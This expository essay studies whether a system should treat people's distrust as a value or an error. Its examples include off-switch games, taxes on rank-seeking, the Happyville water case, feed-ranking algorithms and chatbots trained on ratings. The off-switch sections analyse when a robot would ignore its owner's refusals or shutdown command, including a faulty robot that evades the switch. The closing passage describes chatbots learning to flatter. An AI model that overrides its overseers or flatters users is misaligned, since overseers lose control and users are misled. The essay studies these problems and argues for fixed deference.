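The threshold follows from the last column. Waiting and acting have different results only when she says no, so waiting is better on average as long as the actions she blocks are bad more often than good. At two thirds, the actions she blocks are equally likely to be good or bad. Beyond that, the robot does better on average by ignoring her.

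Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an owner whose refusals have nothing to do with U to a bolt of lightning. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here, s is the average rate at which the owner's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she would switch off any machine, whatever it proposed, then s is zero and the robot can only lose by waiting.

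Unlike distrust, too much trust alone never gives the robot in this example a reason to bypass its owner. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the owner separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the example, if she blocks a share q of the good actions and allows a share r of the bad ones, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − q) − 0.4r. If she allows everything, waiting is worth 0.2, the same as acting.

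### Whether a refusal is a mistake

The calculation assumes that we can say which of the blocked actions were good. Suppose the robot makes 100 proposals, of which 60 would benefit its owner and 40 would harm her. She blocks all 40 harmful ones and 45 of the 60 good ones, so q, the share of good proposals she blocks, is 0.75. Waiting is then worth 0.15 and acting is worth 0.2, so the robot stops asking.

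But perhaps, for 30 of those 45, she dislikes leaving the matter to a machine so much that the action would be worth −1 to her overall. Only 30 of the 100 actions are then good for her, and 70 are bad. Acting is worth −0.4, waiting is still worth 0.15, and the robot should go on asking. The robot has seen the same 85 refusals in both cases, but it bypasses her if it treats her distrust as an error and defers to her if it treats her distrust as something she values. As Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies, it can't work out which to do from the refusals alone.

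The owner may also mean to reject the robot itself, whatever it proposes. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two actions it could propose. If the owner tells it to shut down after the first proposal, the robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, then stays on to propose the second. The post suggests giving her a third answer, "wait", for when she dislikes the proposal but wants the robot to continue. An order to shut down then implies that she sees nothing worth waiting for. This works only if the robot believes she uses "wait" and "shut down" correctly.

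### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A sensible owner may block good actions simply because she can't see what the robot sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot with some code for deleting files. The owner knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the robot knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

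| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, an owner with the old system should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to her on average. An owner with the new system should agree. Always asking is worth 1, but the best plan is worth 1.75. Under that plan, the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The robot sometimes does better by bypassing the switch, even though neither side has made a mistake. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the owner more information can make the robot defer less under the best plan. If the robot could tell her everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision, but a distrustful owner might not believe it.

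Too little distrust can do just as much harm. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket. Picking the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so she expects the pick to be worth 49 and would approve it. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. The robot predicts that she would approve, so it goes ahead with the dangerous pick without asking.

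She would have stepped in if she had put the chance of a hazard above 34 percent, or if she and the robot had both understood that it asks only when it has found a problem. Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which people can't override a machine that chooses not to ask, so their protection depends on the machine having a reason to ask.

In Tong's model the operator learns about the robot from the results of its actions, but a round in which she switches it off produces no result. An operator who is too suspicious is therefore like the lender who stopped lending and never found out that most borrowers repay.

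### Who estimates the owner's distrust

The robot has to estimate q, and its estimate depends on how good it believes its proposals are. If it believes that a share p of them are good, it stops deferring when q exceeds (1 − p)/p. This threshold is 67 percent for p = 0.6, 11 percent for p = 0.9 and about 1 percent for p = 0.99.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. By the robot's estimate, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right, so the robot will book without asking if it expects more than about 1.2 percent of them to be wrong. If the range is −40 to 60 instead, the robot will ask unless it expects more than about 31 percent of her answers to be wrong.

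Neth also points out that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. At an error rate of 2 percent, the robot would be willing to hear her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

This becomes dangerous when the robot's confidence is misplaced. In the earlier example, the owner who makes no mistakes allows the 60 good proposals and blocks the 40 bad ones. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that 95 of the 100 are good. It then thinks at most five of her refusals were justified, so it concludes that she blocked at least 35 of the 95 good ones, or 37 percent. With p at 0.95, it stops deferring once it believes she blocks more than about 5 percent of good proposals. It therefore acts without her, expecting to earn 0.9 per action instead of 0.6, but actually earns 0.2.

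The worse the robot's model is, the more unreasonable the model makes a careful owner look. The fault in the model that justified her distrust also caused the robot to classify that distrust as noise.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the owner, with even odds, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it scores the −50 version as +54. It takes the action whatever the owner orders, even if it has correctly worked out which version she faces. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than she can gain in the others. Adding a shutdown button changes nothing if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot's scores give it no reason to.

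### Robots that weigh orders

The case for letting a robot disobey is that people sometimes give bad orders. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person wants, and decides each time whether to comply. The paper proves that if the robot's model is right and the person sometimes errs, the best such robot outperforms one that always obeys. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best.

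They then gave simulated robots incorrect models of what the person cared about. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Distrust often concerns a feature that the robot's model leaves out. If a household robot has no concept of privacy, it will interpret its owner's orders to stay out of the bedroom as random errors about cleaning.

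Milli and colleagues found that a wrong estimate of the person's reliability did not affect one simple robot, which acts on whichever preferences make the person's orders so far most probable. But they tested random unreliability, whereas a distrustful owner consistently leans towards refusal.

The same robot should obey nearly any first order, since some set of wants would usually justify that order. Milli and colleagues use this to test the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one as a first order. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In simulations, this removed much of the harm from missing features.

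Carey objects that the test relies on other parts of the robot that may also be faulty. Suppose the robot mistakenly records a good action and a bad one under the same name. It will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then choose the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will always ignore the switch.

### Fixed deference and wider uncertainty

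One reply is to stop making obedience depend on the machine's calculations. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how a machine might defer even when it believes it knows better, much as a doctor must sometimes let a patient decide whether to have an anaesthetic to sleep, even when the doctor is confident that he needs it. The report also warns that too much deference could lead to catastrophic errors.

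Suppose a robot's owner blocks every bad action it proposes and 80 percent of the good ones. Deferring is worth 0.12 per decision, so a robot with a sound model loses 0.08 per decision by always deferring. But if a fault has made all of its proposals bad, deferring saves 1 per decision. Always deferring is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 7.4 percent, even with an owner this suspicious. A designer can make this comparison in advance, but a robot can't if its model doesn't allow for the fault.

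In Carey's example, programming the robot to shut down on command raises the owner's average result from a loss to a gain of 0.9. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid receiving the command. If the reward for shutting down is large, a sound robot will shut down too and do no work. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the command slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a slight gain, for instance from reusing the button's parts. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could verify, in a robot with a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

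*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) looks for a similar separation within the robot's model of what people want. It requires that preferences about shutdown not depend on preferences about the robot's other actions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing technical solutions make machines perform much worse, and that the need for them rests on assumptions that still lack support. He compares a machine to his dog, which wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. A machine could likewise prefer to keep working only until someone tells it to stop.

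The other reply is to make the robot less certain about what its owner wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the owner is fallible, a robot will keep its off switch only if it has this uncertainty. In the paper's example, she and the robot start from the same probabilities and both know it, which the paper concedes is unlikely in practice. It is especially unlikely when she distrusts the robot, since she may distrust it for having the wrong probabilities.

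A robot that allowed for faults in its own model could at least recognise 40 refusals out of 100 as a possible sign of one. But somebody has to decide how likely the robot should think such faults are. Neth objects that designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right starting probabilities are presumably just as hard to write down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants lowers the value of its work, and more steeply when it has many actions to choose from. The protection that uncertainty provides fades as the robot learns, because it has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain, and none once it is certain.

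Fixed deference is the safer choice for the off switch, because it doesn't require the robot to be right about its owner or itself. The robot can still form a view of why its owner switched it off, and use it when it is running again. If it thinks she was too suspicious, it can show her records of how its earlier actions turned out, as an assistant might show the pessimistic lender her borrowers' repayment records. The owner can then check the robot's records against what she has seen.

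## Governments that accept or overrule their citizens' concerns

A government that taxes people who care about rank may not need to know whether their concern is an error, whereas the robot with the off switch needed to know whether its owner's distrust was an error to decide whether to defer to her. In *Paternalism against Veblen*, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018) compared the income taxes that two governments would choose when citizens care how much they consume relative to others. A welfarist government accepts this concern as part of what people want. A paternalist government gives it no weight, perhaps because it regards the concern as envy and agrees with Harsanyi that envy shouldn't count. The two governments' rules for setting tax rates were often very similar, and in several cases identical.

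### Why both governments choose the same tax

Suppose a man can work an extra hour and spend the pay. What he buys is worth 6 to him in itself, and another 4 because it raises him relative to other people. Without a tax, he will work the hour if he values the free time at less than 10.

Let a stand for the 6 and s for the 4. If people compare themselves with the average, his spending raises the average and everyone else falls slightly behind. In a town of 1,000 people who all care about rank as much as he does, each of the others loses about 0.004, which adds up to 4. The welfarist government counts both his gain in standing and their losses, so for society the hour's pay is worth

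a + s − s = a

The paternalist government ignores standing and also arrives at *a*, so both governments want him to work only if his free time is worth less than 6.

They can do this with an income tax of s/(a + s), or 40 percent. He then keeps 60 percent of his pay, and what he buys with it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to him. The government can return the revenue to citizens in equal payments. Without the tax, everyone works the hour and nobody gets ahead, so a person whose free time is worth 9 gives it up for something that turns out to be worth 6.

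The fraction s/(a + s) is the degree of positionality, which the surveys about imaginary incomes tried to measure. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) reports that estimates of the average for consumption range from 0.2 to 0.6. In this simple case, the right tax could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent under either government, and it depends more on how strongly people care about rank than on whether the government approves of that concern.

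But the two governments agree only because each treats gains and losses in standing alike. The table adds two governments that don't.

| What the government counts | Value of the hour's pay | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| His gain in standing and others' losses | 6 + 4 − 4 = 6 | 40% |
| Neither | 6 | 40% |
| Only his gain | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0% |
| Only others' losses | 6 − 4 = 2 | 80% |

A government that followed Harsanyi's list, which rejects envy but not pride, would be in the third row.

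Gains and losses still cancel out when people want rank as a means to something else. For example, when a larger house brings a place at a better school, one family gains a place that another loses.

The governments would defend the tax differently, though. One would say that the man's spending harms his neighbours, and the other that he should behave as if rank didn't matter. The choice of defence could affect whether voters accept the tax. Aronsson and colleagues cite a survey by Weinzierl in which Americans were sceptical of redistribution based on envy, even where its direct effect would increase welfare.

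### Where the two governments disagree

In the 2014 version of their tax paper, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman give two cases in which the formulas match exactly if governments can use ideal taxes. Either everyone compares themselves with the average and is equally positional, or people compare themselves only with others of their own type.

Suppose half the town cares about rank as much as the man does, and the other half doesn't care at all. For the first half, 40 cents of the benefit of each dollar spent comes from rank. When anyone spends a dollar, the loss to others is therefore worth 20 cents, the average of 40 and zero. The welfarist government taxes everybody at 20 percent, including people who don't care about rank, because their spending also lowers other people's rank. The paternalist government taxes the first half at 40 percent and the second half at nothing, because the second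 half has no concern for rank to correct. If each half compared itself only with its own members, the welfarist government would also tax the first half at 40 percent and the second half at nothing.

The welfarist government needs to know only the average concern for rank, while the paternalist one must know which citizens have it. If it can't tell who does, it must charge everyone the same rate, which will be close to 20 percent if both halves respond to taxes in the same way.

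Comparisons with foreigners drive the governments further apart. If α is the share of the comparison that people make with their own compatriots, a welfarist national government values the hour's pay at

a + (1 − α) · s

With α at one half, this is 8, and the tax falls to 20 percent. The government counts what its citizens gain over foreigners but not what the foreigners lose. If an identical country next door does the same, neither gets ahead, and people in both give up free time worth up to 8 for things worth 6. The paternalist government keeps its tax at 40 percent. Aronsson and colleagues find that paternalist governments acting separately have reason to choose what is best for the world as a whole, while welfarist ones typically don't.

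A policy that is a tax under one kind of government can even become a subsidy under the other. In Aronsson and colleagues' model, people can save and may want to rank high in both consumption and wealth. The first wish leads them to spend too much and the second to save too much. If the two wishes are equally strong and people compare themselves only with compatriots, the effects cancel out and neither kind of government intervenes.

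If standing accounts for 40 percent of the benefit of consumption and 30 percent of the benefit of wealth, the paternalist government subsidises saving, because the wish to outspend others is stronger than the wish to be wealthier than them. But if people compare their wealth only with compatriots and make half of their consumption comparisons with foreigners, the welfarist government weighs 30 percent for wealth against 20 percent for consumption, and so taxes saving. In a 2020 version of the paper, Aronsson and colleagues say that only philosophical considerations can settle which policy is best in such a case. Nobody has estimated how positional wealth is, so it isn't known whether any real economy is like this.

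Within one country, governments that accept their citizens' concerns may often differ little from those that overrule them. In Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's simulations, the two often had similar tax levels and overall redistribution. Some differences remain when governments can't use ideal taxes, even under conditions that would otherwise make their policies match.

### Trouble in Happyville

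Portney's *Trouble in Happyville* (1992) describes a case in which the decision seems to depend entirely on whether distrust counts as a value or an error. The reader is Director of Environmental Protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may be causing the town's high cancer rate, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed.

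The Director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, to test the substance. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They can't prove it is harmless, but they would stake their reputations on it. The Director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents are deeply sceptical of all government officials and remain frightened.

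Portney asks how large the yearly benefits of removing the substance would be. Economists usually measure benefits by what people are willing to pay, which gives $1 million. But if the experts are right, the treatment would prevent no cases of cancer. The residents' wishes for cleaner water don't cancel out as wishes for higher rank did, because satisfying one resident doesn't make the neighbours' water worse.

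The case for respecting the residents' wish is that they agree with one another and would be spending their own money. They may also care about things the experts didn't measure. Margolis's *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* describes the prevailing view that experts consider a narrow range of consequences, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary and whether the authorities have earned their trust. Margolis disputes this view, and it doesn't fit Happyville very well, because people there want the treatment out of fear of cancer.

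In September 2019, official chemists in Switzerland found pesticide residues in the drinking water of 170,000 people, and readers of one newspaper posted 1,000 angry comments. In Horizons' *Unfounded fears only disappear after one or two generations* (2019), the risk researcher Michael Siegrist accepts that the amounts were harmless and explains that people expect water to be pure because they see it as a product of nature. Some of the readers may have been wrong about the danger. Others may have just wanted water without pesticides, and a toxicologist couldn't show that they were mistaken. A government could tell the two groups apart by asking whether they would still pay for cleaner water if they were convinced the residues were harmless.

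### Informing people

If the residents are only mistaken, the obvious remedy is to correct them. Portney rules this out by assuming that the Director has tried and failed. But the residents heard the results from an official, and they distrust officials. They might believe the results if they heard them directly from the campaign group's scientists, just as some of the men in Oakland accepted a test from one doctor that they would have refused from another.

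Hearing that other people have drunk the water safely may not reassure residents much. In a large national survey about tap water, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) found that people's own experiences affected their beliefs about the risk more strongly and consistently than other people's experiences. Only their own experiences made them more likely to drink bottled water. But residents of Happyville can't easily learn from their own experience, because drinking the water for a year without getting cancer is little evidence that it's safe.

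### Fear as a harm

Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, argues that fear is itself bad for people, and that regulators should count it as they already count coughs and headaches. On this view, the treatment can benefit the residents even though it would prevent no illness, which someone who wants to overrule them will deny. Regulators would predict how many days of fear a measure would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price per day, based on interviews about what people would pay to avoid a day of fear. If each resident of Happyville is afraid on 100 days a year, and a day of fear is priced at $3, removing the substance is worth $300 a year per resident, provided that it ends the fear.

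This is less than the $1,000 that residents would pay, because most of that sum is for protection from a cancer risk that doesn't exist. Adler therefore thinks that the public's perception of risk shouldn't determine regulation, since fear is only one of many effects on welfare. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, reaches a similar position with a different argument, which assumes that policy should aim at people's expected welfare rather than at satisfying their preferences. On this view, the real risk matters because it makes people ill, and the perceived risk matters because people suffer mentally from it and act on it.

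If a regulator counts fear, people can influence its decisions by frightening the public. A company that sells filters could spread rumours about the water, and the resulting fear would count as a reason to buy its filters. The fear is real even though the company caused it, so a regulator that counts it should also count the harm of encouraging more rumours.

It also matters who pays. In his second question, Portney supposes that the substance came from a factory, which has been sued. He asks whether people who put the benefits at $1 million would also support damages of $1 million a year. They can consistently say no, because residents who pay for the treatment bear the cost of their own mistake, while damages would pass that cost to someone else. Vallentyne similarly counted suspect satisfactions only where nobody lost by them. But the factory did put the substance in the water, so there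 is a better case for making it pay $300,000 a year for the fear than for making it pay for a cancer risk that the experts can't find.

### Regulators who use citizens' beliefs or their own

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) models two kinds of Director. A populist Director does what is best for the citizens given their belief that the water is unsafe, so he invests in cleaning it. A paternalistic Director relies on his own belief that the water is safe, but he may also invest because he must consider how citizens will respond if he doesn't.

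Residents who fear their tap water are likely to buy bottled water. In a talk broadcast by PBS, the political scientist Manuel Teodoro linked distrust of government to many Americans' habit of buying bottled water when tap water is cheaper and more rigorously regulated. Suppose each resident of Happyville spends $400 a year on bottled water and would go back to the tap if the town treated the water. The paternalistic Director can count that saving as a benefit of treatment, along with the relief from fear.

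| What the Director counts | Yearly benefit per resident |
|---|---|
| What residents are willing to pay | $1,000 |
| Illness prevented, according to the experts | $0 |
| Illness prevented and fear relieved | $300 |
| Illness prevented, fear relieved and bottled water saved | $700 |

If treatment cost $600 per resident, a populist Director and a paternalistic one who counts everything in the last row would both treat the water. They would disagree only if it cost between $700 and $1,000.

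*Regulating an agent with different beliefs* goes further, finding that in many situations the best policy depends on how far citizens' beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether citizens overestimate or underestimate the risk. Water treatment suggests how this can happen, because it reduces the harm from either mistake. It saves people the cost of bottled water if they fear water that is safe, and keeps them from getting ill if they are careless about water that is dangerous. *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (Johansson-Stenman, 2008) likewise uses one framework for different misjudged risks, and includes taxes on unhealthy food among the remedies.

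The paternalistic Director's argument for treating the water fails if treatment doesn't change what people do. The residents distrust officials, and an official would run the treatment plant. Flint, Michigan, has clean water again after its water crisis, but its mayor said that residents' trust in the government to meet their needs was at an all-time low, according to Politico's *Flint Has Clean Water Now. Why Won't People Drink It?* If half of Happyville's residents stayed frightened and kept buying bottled water, the benefit would fall from $700 to $350.

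Giving distrustful people the regulation they ask for may also prolong their distrust. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, found that countries where people trust less have much more government regulation. In their model, distrust makes people demand regulation, and regulation discourages trust. People in low-trust countries want more intervention even though they know the government is corrupt, much as the people of Happyville want a treatment plant from officials they don't believe. A comparison between countries can't establish that regulation keeps trust low, but it gives the Director a reason to prefer a remedy that residents can check for themselves.

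### When the officials are wrong

Portney assumes the experts are as reliable as experts can be, but real officials are less reliable. The Guardian's *'Nothing to worry about. The water is fine'* recounts that when Flint's water began to smell foul and people who showered in it developed rashes, state officials repeatedly said there was nothing to worry about. Many residents believed the officials and kept drinking water that was poisoning them, when more distrust would have protected them.

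Even a small chance that the experts are wrong can change the Director's decision. Suppose treatment costs $800 per resident and brings $700 in relief from fear and savings on bottles, and that if the experts are wrong, untreated water does each resident $20,000 worth of harm a year. The Director should then treat the water if the chance that they are wrong is above 0.5 percent, because 0.5 percent of $20,000 is $100, which covers the gap between the cost and the other benefits. Ten independent experts might justify putting the chance lower than that, but the assurances of a department defending its own record would not. The residents' distrust is also evidence about this chance, if it reflects how often officials have misled them before.

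### A machine that acts for many people

A machine that serves a whole town can act without deciding whether a motive is a value or an error, if the best action is the same either way. For example, if Happyville's treatment costs $500 per resident, the machine can recommend it under either assumption, as long as residents would trust the treated water. At $850, it needs to find out whether residents want pure water or only want to avoid cancer, and how confident it is in the experts.

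For rank, the two assumptions lead to the same action only if the machine also counts the people who fall behind. An assistant that works for one man is like a national government whose citizens compare themselves only with foreigners. It doesn't count the people he overtakes, so the extra hour's pay is worth 10 if the assistant counts his wish for rank and 6 if it doesn't. It therefore has to decide whether he values rank and whether that value should count.

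A machine that advised everyone in the town could arrive at 6 on either assumption, but unlike a government, it couldn't tax them. If it advised a woman whose free time is worth 8 against working the extra hour, she would do better to ignore the advice or switch to a rival assistant that counted the other 4. The advice would help her only if the machine could also get most other people to turn down the extra hour.

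The policies available to a government can matter as much as whether it judges a concern to be a value or an error. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) proposes that economists specify how many people are rational, which policies the government can use and what it knows about people before asking which policy is best. Suppose 900 residents of Happyville want their water treated only because they wrongly believe a substance in it causes cancer, and the other 100 want pure water even though they know the substance is harmless. A treatment plant would have to serve all of them or none. A machine that could arrange a $500 filter for any home that wanted one would give the 100 what they value without charging their neighbours for it. A frightened resident could also buy a filter, for less than his $850 share of the plant, and stop paying for it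 if he came to trust the tap water.

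## Social media feeds and chatbots that learn from reactions

A social media feed can show each user something different, so it doesn't have to choose one policy for everybody. But it has to infer what each user wants, mostly from clicks, likes, replies and shares. People reply to posts that enrage them as well as to posts they enjoy, and a learner that counts replies may treat both as signs that the user wants more such posts.

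### How a reply becomes a want

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published its core ranking formula. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that models trained on past behaviour predict how likely a user is to react to a tweet in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and places tweets with higher totals higher in the feed. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the first published weights made a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet.

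Suppose the system can show a woman either a friend's holiday photo or an insult from a politician she detests.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.39 |
| Politician's insult | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1.37 |

The insult scores three and a half times as high, although she is far less likely to like it. If she replies angrily, the models learn to predict more replies of that kind. The formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, so she could have trained it by marking such tweets as uninteresting instead of arguing. Twitter soon changed the weights. xAI's *X algorithm* describes a later version in which one large model predicts the reactions, but the final score is still a weighted combination of those predictions.

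In autumn 2024, Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 values, including tolerance, hedonism and dominance, and compared their answers with the values expressed in the posts each user saw. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that posts from accounts people followed reflected their values, while the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but they were where the researchers found a meaningful mismatch between users' values and the posts they engaged with. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher, says in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms treat both anger and agreement as a desire for more of the same.

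Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that angry replies had led the system to show people more posts that provoked them. He said the company then multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this cut such provocation by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but the change makes sense. It relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, in this case that a reply to a friend is a better sign of what someone wants than a reply to a stranger. Most of us would agree, but the replies themselves don't show this.

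### What users thought of the tweets chosen for them

Users are substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents than other posts, according to *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). That doesn't prove that ranking algorithms push hostility on people who don't want it, since some users may choose to follow angry accounts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices about whom to follow.

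In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets shuffled together. For every tweet, they answered questions about its author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

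The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers ordinarily vary). Most of these differences are modest.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
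| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better, but they liked its political choices less. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. A learner that judged preferences by time spent would therefore conclude that users were getting what they wanted, including the political tweets they said they would rather not see.

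Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that a company keeps its users by pleasing them. But readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The audit covers only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also asked participants to consider every tweet, when they would normally scroll past many.

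### Ranking by what people say they want

The obvious fix is to rank tweets by users' answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

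However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents, and its effect on readers' feelings about either side didn't differ significantly from that of the algorithm's feed. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since the feed drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

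This suggests that people want some of the hostility in their feeds, even on reflection. A reader may want attacks on her opponents because she enjoys seeing them humiliated or because she thinks the criticism is fair. Harsanyi would exclude the first reason and count the second, but her answer of "yes" doesn't show which reason she had.

Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Favouring one's own race may therefore be partly a reflex that people correct when they stop to think, and a learner could treat it as an error. Favouring one's own party looks more deliberate. If so, discounting it will require a moral reason.

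A feed can be made less hostile without overriding readers' ratings. Readers rated twenty tweets with only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase readers' exposure to their own side. Readers had given the tied tweets the same score, so by their own account they lost nothing. The method therefore doesn't require judging whether their hostile wants are legitimate.

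### Hostility that comes partly from the feed

The learner may have helped to produce the users' feelings that it interprets as evidence. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, general distrust of people and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

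After three ordinary days, the extension reranked feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91 percent compared with a control group. In the other it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group afterwards, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each difference to the change in American partisan feeling over about three years. Either true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

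Users were assigned to feeds at random, so the groups presumably had similar feelings at first. A learner that measured their coldness a week later and recorded it as a fixed taste would have been recording, in part, the effect of the feed. It might then show the colder users more hostile posts, which would make its mistake harder to detect. But the change was only two or three degrees out of a hundred, so one week of posts explains little of the hostility between the parties. Coldness is also not quite the same as distrust, since someone can dislike her opponents and still expect them to repay a loan.

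An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, is more relevant to distrust because it measured what people believe about others. For two months around the 2024 election, researchers gave participants one of three feeds (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and constant posters. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling?* reports that ranking by engagement made users think politics was more polarised. The third feed reduced divisive content, and people enjoyed the platform more.

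Such a belief can simply be a mistake caused by a skewed sample. Suppose 5 out of 100 political opponents post only insults, and post 20 times as often as each of the other 95. They will write 100 out of every 195 posts. A reader who treats the posts as a fair sample of her opponents will conclude that about half of them are abusive, even before the feed ranks posts by engagement. She is like the lender with a pessimistic view of borrowers, except that a machine selects her information. A feed that shows fewer posts from constant posters can correct her picture of other people without overriding anything she values.

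*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on X's actual algorithm. The experiment randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed it. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed how people felt about the two parties. This is compatible with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, because removing nine tenths of hostile posts is a more targeted change than switching between two feeds that both contain them. But it means that their experiment showed what a feed can do to people's feelings rather than what X's feed normally does.

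Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events towards conservative positions, but switching it off did not move them back. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. A list of followed accounts, which the audit of Twitter used as its baseline, can therefore carry an algorithm's influence even though it looks like a record of deliberate choices. If an earlier version of the learner recommended some of those accounts, the learner will treat its own influence as the user's taste.

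### Chatbots that learn to agree

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a small bias in the ratings can have a large effect. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers. Training will give that answer a slightly higher score, and a chatbot that always chooses the higher score will flatter everyone, including the 40 percent who prefer the other answer.

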